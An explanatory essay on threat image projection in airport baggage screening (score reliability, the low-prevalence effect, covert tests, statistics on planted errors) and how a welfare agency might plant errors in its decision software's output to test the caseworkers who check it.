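An employer can use a screener's score to judge her only if the score depends more on skill than on luck. Psychologists call this reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. At a reliability of 0.7, 30 per cent of the variation is noise.

In the first results, planted threats measured individual skill poorly. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 cabin baggage screeners for seven months and compared their scores on odd and even days. If the scores had measured skill well, the same screeners would have done best on both sets of days, but the correlation was only 0.33, even with all seven months of data. The planted threats were so easy that nearly everyone caught nearly all of them, so the differences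 between screeners' scores were mostly luck.

The method worked much better with a harder library. Among 74 hold baggage screeners, the same correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six months or more. Screeners also differed greatly in how often they raised an alarm when TIP had planted nothing, with rates from 0 to 19 per cent at the cabin checkpoint. A screener who raises the alarm often will catch more planted guns without being any better at recognising them.

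In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. They confirmed that reliability grows with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. Under this formula, if a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

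A screener's score needed an average of 125 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. It needed 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. A reliability of 0.9 needed 481 images, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months.

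The number of images needed for 0.7 also doubled during the study, from 93 to 189, because average scores rose and bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had simply learned the images, at least 10 per cent of which the airport replaced each year.

Training probably accounts for some of the rise. Schwaninger and Wales report that screeners improved over a year of computer-based training that became harder as they got better. But people may learn to recognise only the threats they practise on. In a laboratory experiment, people who spent five sessions looking for knives in X-ray images of bags became better at recognising the knives but no better at scanning the bags. Their performance fell when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives.

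Some airports may judge screeners on too few images. A vendor's notice, Airport Suppliers' *Security Training & Consultancy*, describes a European rule under which screeners must retrain if they see fewer than 80 planted images in four months or catch less than 75 per cent of them. With 80 images, a screener who catches 70 per cent in the long run would pass about one time in five, and one who catches 80 per cent would fail about one time in ten.

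Unrealistic images are another problem, because a screener who learns to spot odd-looking pictures could score well and still miss a real gun. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Such faults appeared in 8 per cent of the images with a threat in a bag, compared with 65 per cent of those with a threat among loose items in a tray.

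### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in a simulated baggage task. When they cut the share of bags containing a threat from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to decide that nothing was there, but they weren't reliably worse at distinguishing targets from harmless objects. The size of the effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish striking results, so the true average effect is probably smaller.

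Wolfe's team also tested newly trained American airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners inspected five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. They were better at spotting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

Detection may be even worse for the rarest targets. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at spotting items that almost never appeared. Players have less at stake than screeners, but the result is worrying for anyone overseeing an AI system that makes one mistake in a thousand.

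Planted threats might help with this as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. But when students had to look for both T and O, and every planted display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. An agency that plants only income errors may therefore not help its caseworkers notice confused tenants.

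Other remedies have mostly failed. In earlier experiments described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forcing people to slow down or having them search in pairs didn't help. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped but also caused more false alarms, an increase Becker and colleagues did not find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan, so for its most serious decisions, an agency might do better to pay for a second caseworker.

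Planting errors also changes the performance the agency is trying to measure. If the software is wrong in one file per thousand and the agency plants errors in another 30, the caseworker meets 31 times as many errors as usual. Her score measures how well she works when errors are that common. If the agency planted errors during only one month a year, she would probably catch a smaller share of errors in the other eleven months than her score suggested.

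### Covert tests

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real prohibited item, or a realistic imitation, through the checkpoint. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites press coverage for miss rates as high as 95 per cent among baggage screeners, but the American tests covered more than baggage. In one test, an investigator set off an alarm, and the officer who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. TIP could not have revealed that failure, because it tests only how well people read X-ray images.

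Buser and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using 1,184 covert tests with items hidden in cabin baggage. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items, a lower rate than with planted images. Those with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests, with an increase of one standard deviation in TIP score raising the odds of finding a real item by nearly half. The planted images therefore distinguished stronger screeners from weaker ones, but overstated how well screeners detected real items.

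TIP and covert test results can differ for several reasons. Some planted images are unrealistically easy to spot, while covert testers can choose difficult hiding places. A screener who presses the button and sees that TIP planted nothing may also wrongly assume that the bag is safe, particularly if she has only ever encountered planted threats. Covert tests keep screeners expecting real threats, but there are too few tests to judge individuals, with an average of 2.5 per screener in Buser and colleagues' data.

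A welfare agency could run covert tests by submitting fictitious applications that it knows its software will wrongly refuse. These would test whether the caseworker catches the error and what happens after she objects. If her manager reinstated a refusal she had corrected, the agency would fail the test even though she had passed.

### How many planted errors prove competence

A regulator might want proof that a caseworker catches at least 90 per cent of the software's errors. The simplest test allows no misses. If she catches exactly 90 per cent, and the planted errors are equally hard and independent of one another, her chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 0.052 for 28 errors and 0.047 for 29. A caseworker whose true rate is 90 per cent or lower would therefore catch all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on 29 errors shows with 95 per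 cent confidence that her rate is above 90 per cent. At the same confidence level, proving a rate of 95 per cent takes 59 errors without a miss, and 99 per cent takes 299.

Many good overseers would fail this test. A caseworker whose true catch rate is 95 per cent, well above the standard, has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29 planted errors. The regulator can allow a miss or two, but must then plant more errors to keep the same level of proof.

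| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed to prove 90% | Chance of passing if she really catches 95% | Chance of passing if she really catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

Shorter tests prove much less. A caseworker who catches 18 of 20 errors scores 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. Someone whose true rate is only 75 per cent would catch 18 or more about one time in eleven.

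When the system is good, real errors are too rare to reach these numbers quickly. If a caseworker reviews 40 files a day and the software is wrong in one file in a hundred, she will encounter 29 real errors in about 73 working days. If it is wrong in one in a thousand, she will need more than three years, and the software will probably have changed several times by then.

Planting errors in 3 per cent of her files, about the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, would test her 29 times in five weeks. If caseworkers differ about as much as screeners do, ranking them with a reliability of 0.8 would take about ten months. Measuring the overall performance of an office with 30 caseworkers would be much faster, because the office would collect about 36 results a day.

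### Planting errors in an AI system's output

An agency could copy the checkpoint version of TIP by changing the software's recommendation on a real application. The file would look authentic, but if the caseworker missed the error, a tenant might lose her housing benefit. The software would have to stop the decision before it took effect, tell the caseworker about the test and have her decide again using the original recommendation. The agency would also need to know the right answer beforehand, which it doesn't on a new application because the original recommendation may itself be wrong.

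A complete test file, like those used for hold baggage, avoids both problems. The agency can have experienced officials decide a closed case again, then change the names and dates and attach a wrong recommendation. No tenant is waiting for the result, but the agency must still keep the file out of its payments, letters and statistics, and out of any data it uses to retrain the software. A caseworker who phones the tenant will discover that the tenant doesn't exist, just as a checkpoint screener, who can see the bags, would notice that a fictional bag was missing. For jobs with a lot of personal contact, the agency may therefore have to use real files and delay the decisions.

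The agency could check whether the test files are realistic by asking caseworkers to pick them out of a mix of test and real files. If they guess better than chance, some detail, such as a missing scan or an old form, is showing them which files are tests. The agency should also give some test files a correct recommendation, or caseworkers will learn that every test file contains an error.

After each software update, the agency could run its test files through the new version, keep those the software still gets wrong and retire most of the others. It would then need people to decide a sample of recent cases again to find new kinds of error. If the new version is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, checking 2,000 files would uncover about 20 errors. Offices that use the same software could share this work. The UK already has a shared library for airports, listed in the Department for Transport's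 *Threat image projection library software*.

Test files also become less useful between updates as caseworkers come to recognise them. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when average scores approach 90 per cent. Doing the same would make an agency's test harder, so the agency should keep a small, secret set of unchanged files to tell whether a fall in scores comes from the new files or from a decline in staff performance.

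Finally, the agency has to decide when to tell caseworkers their results. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people even more inclined to decide that nothing was there, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. A caseworker who was told after each correct approval that she was right might likewise become less watchful. With fictitious files, the agency can withhold results during the day and show her at the end of the week which planted errors she missed.
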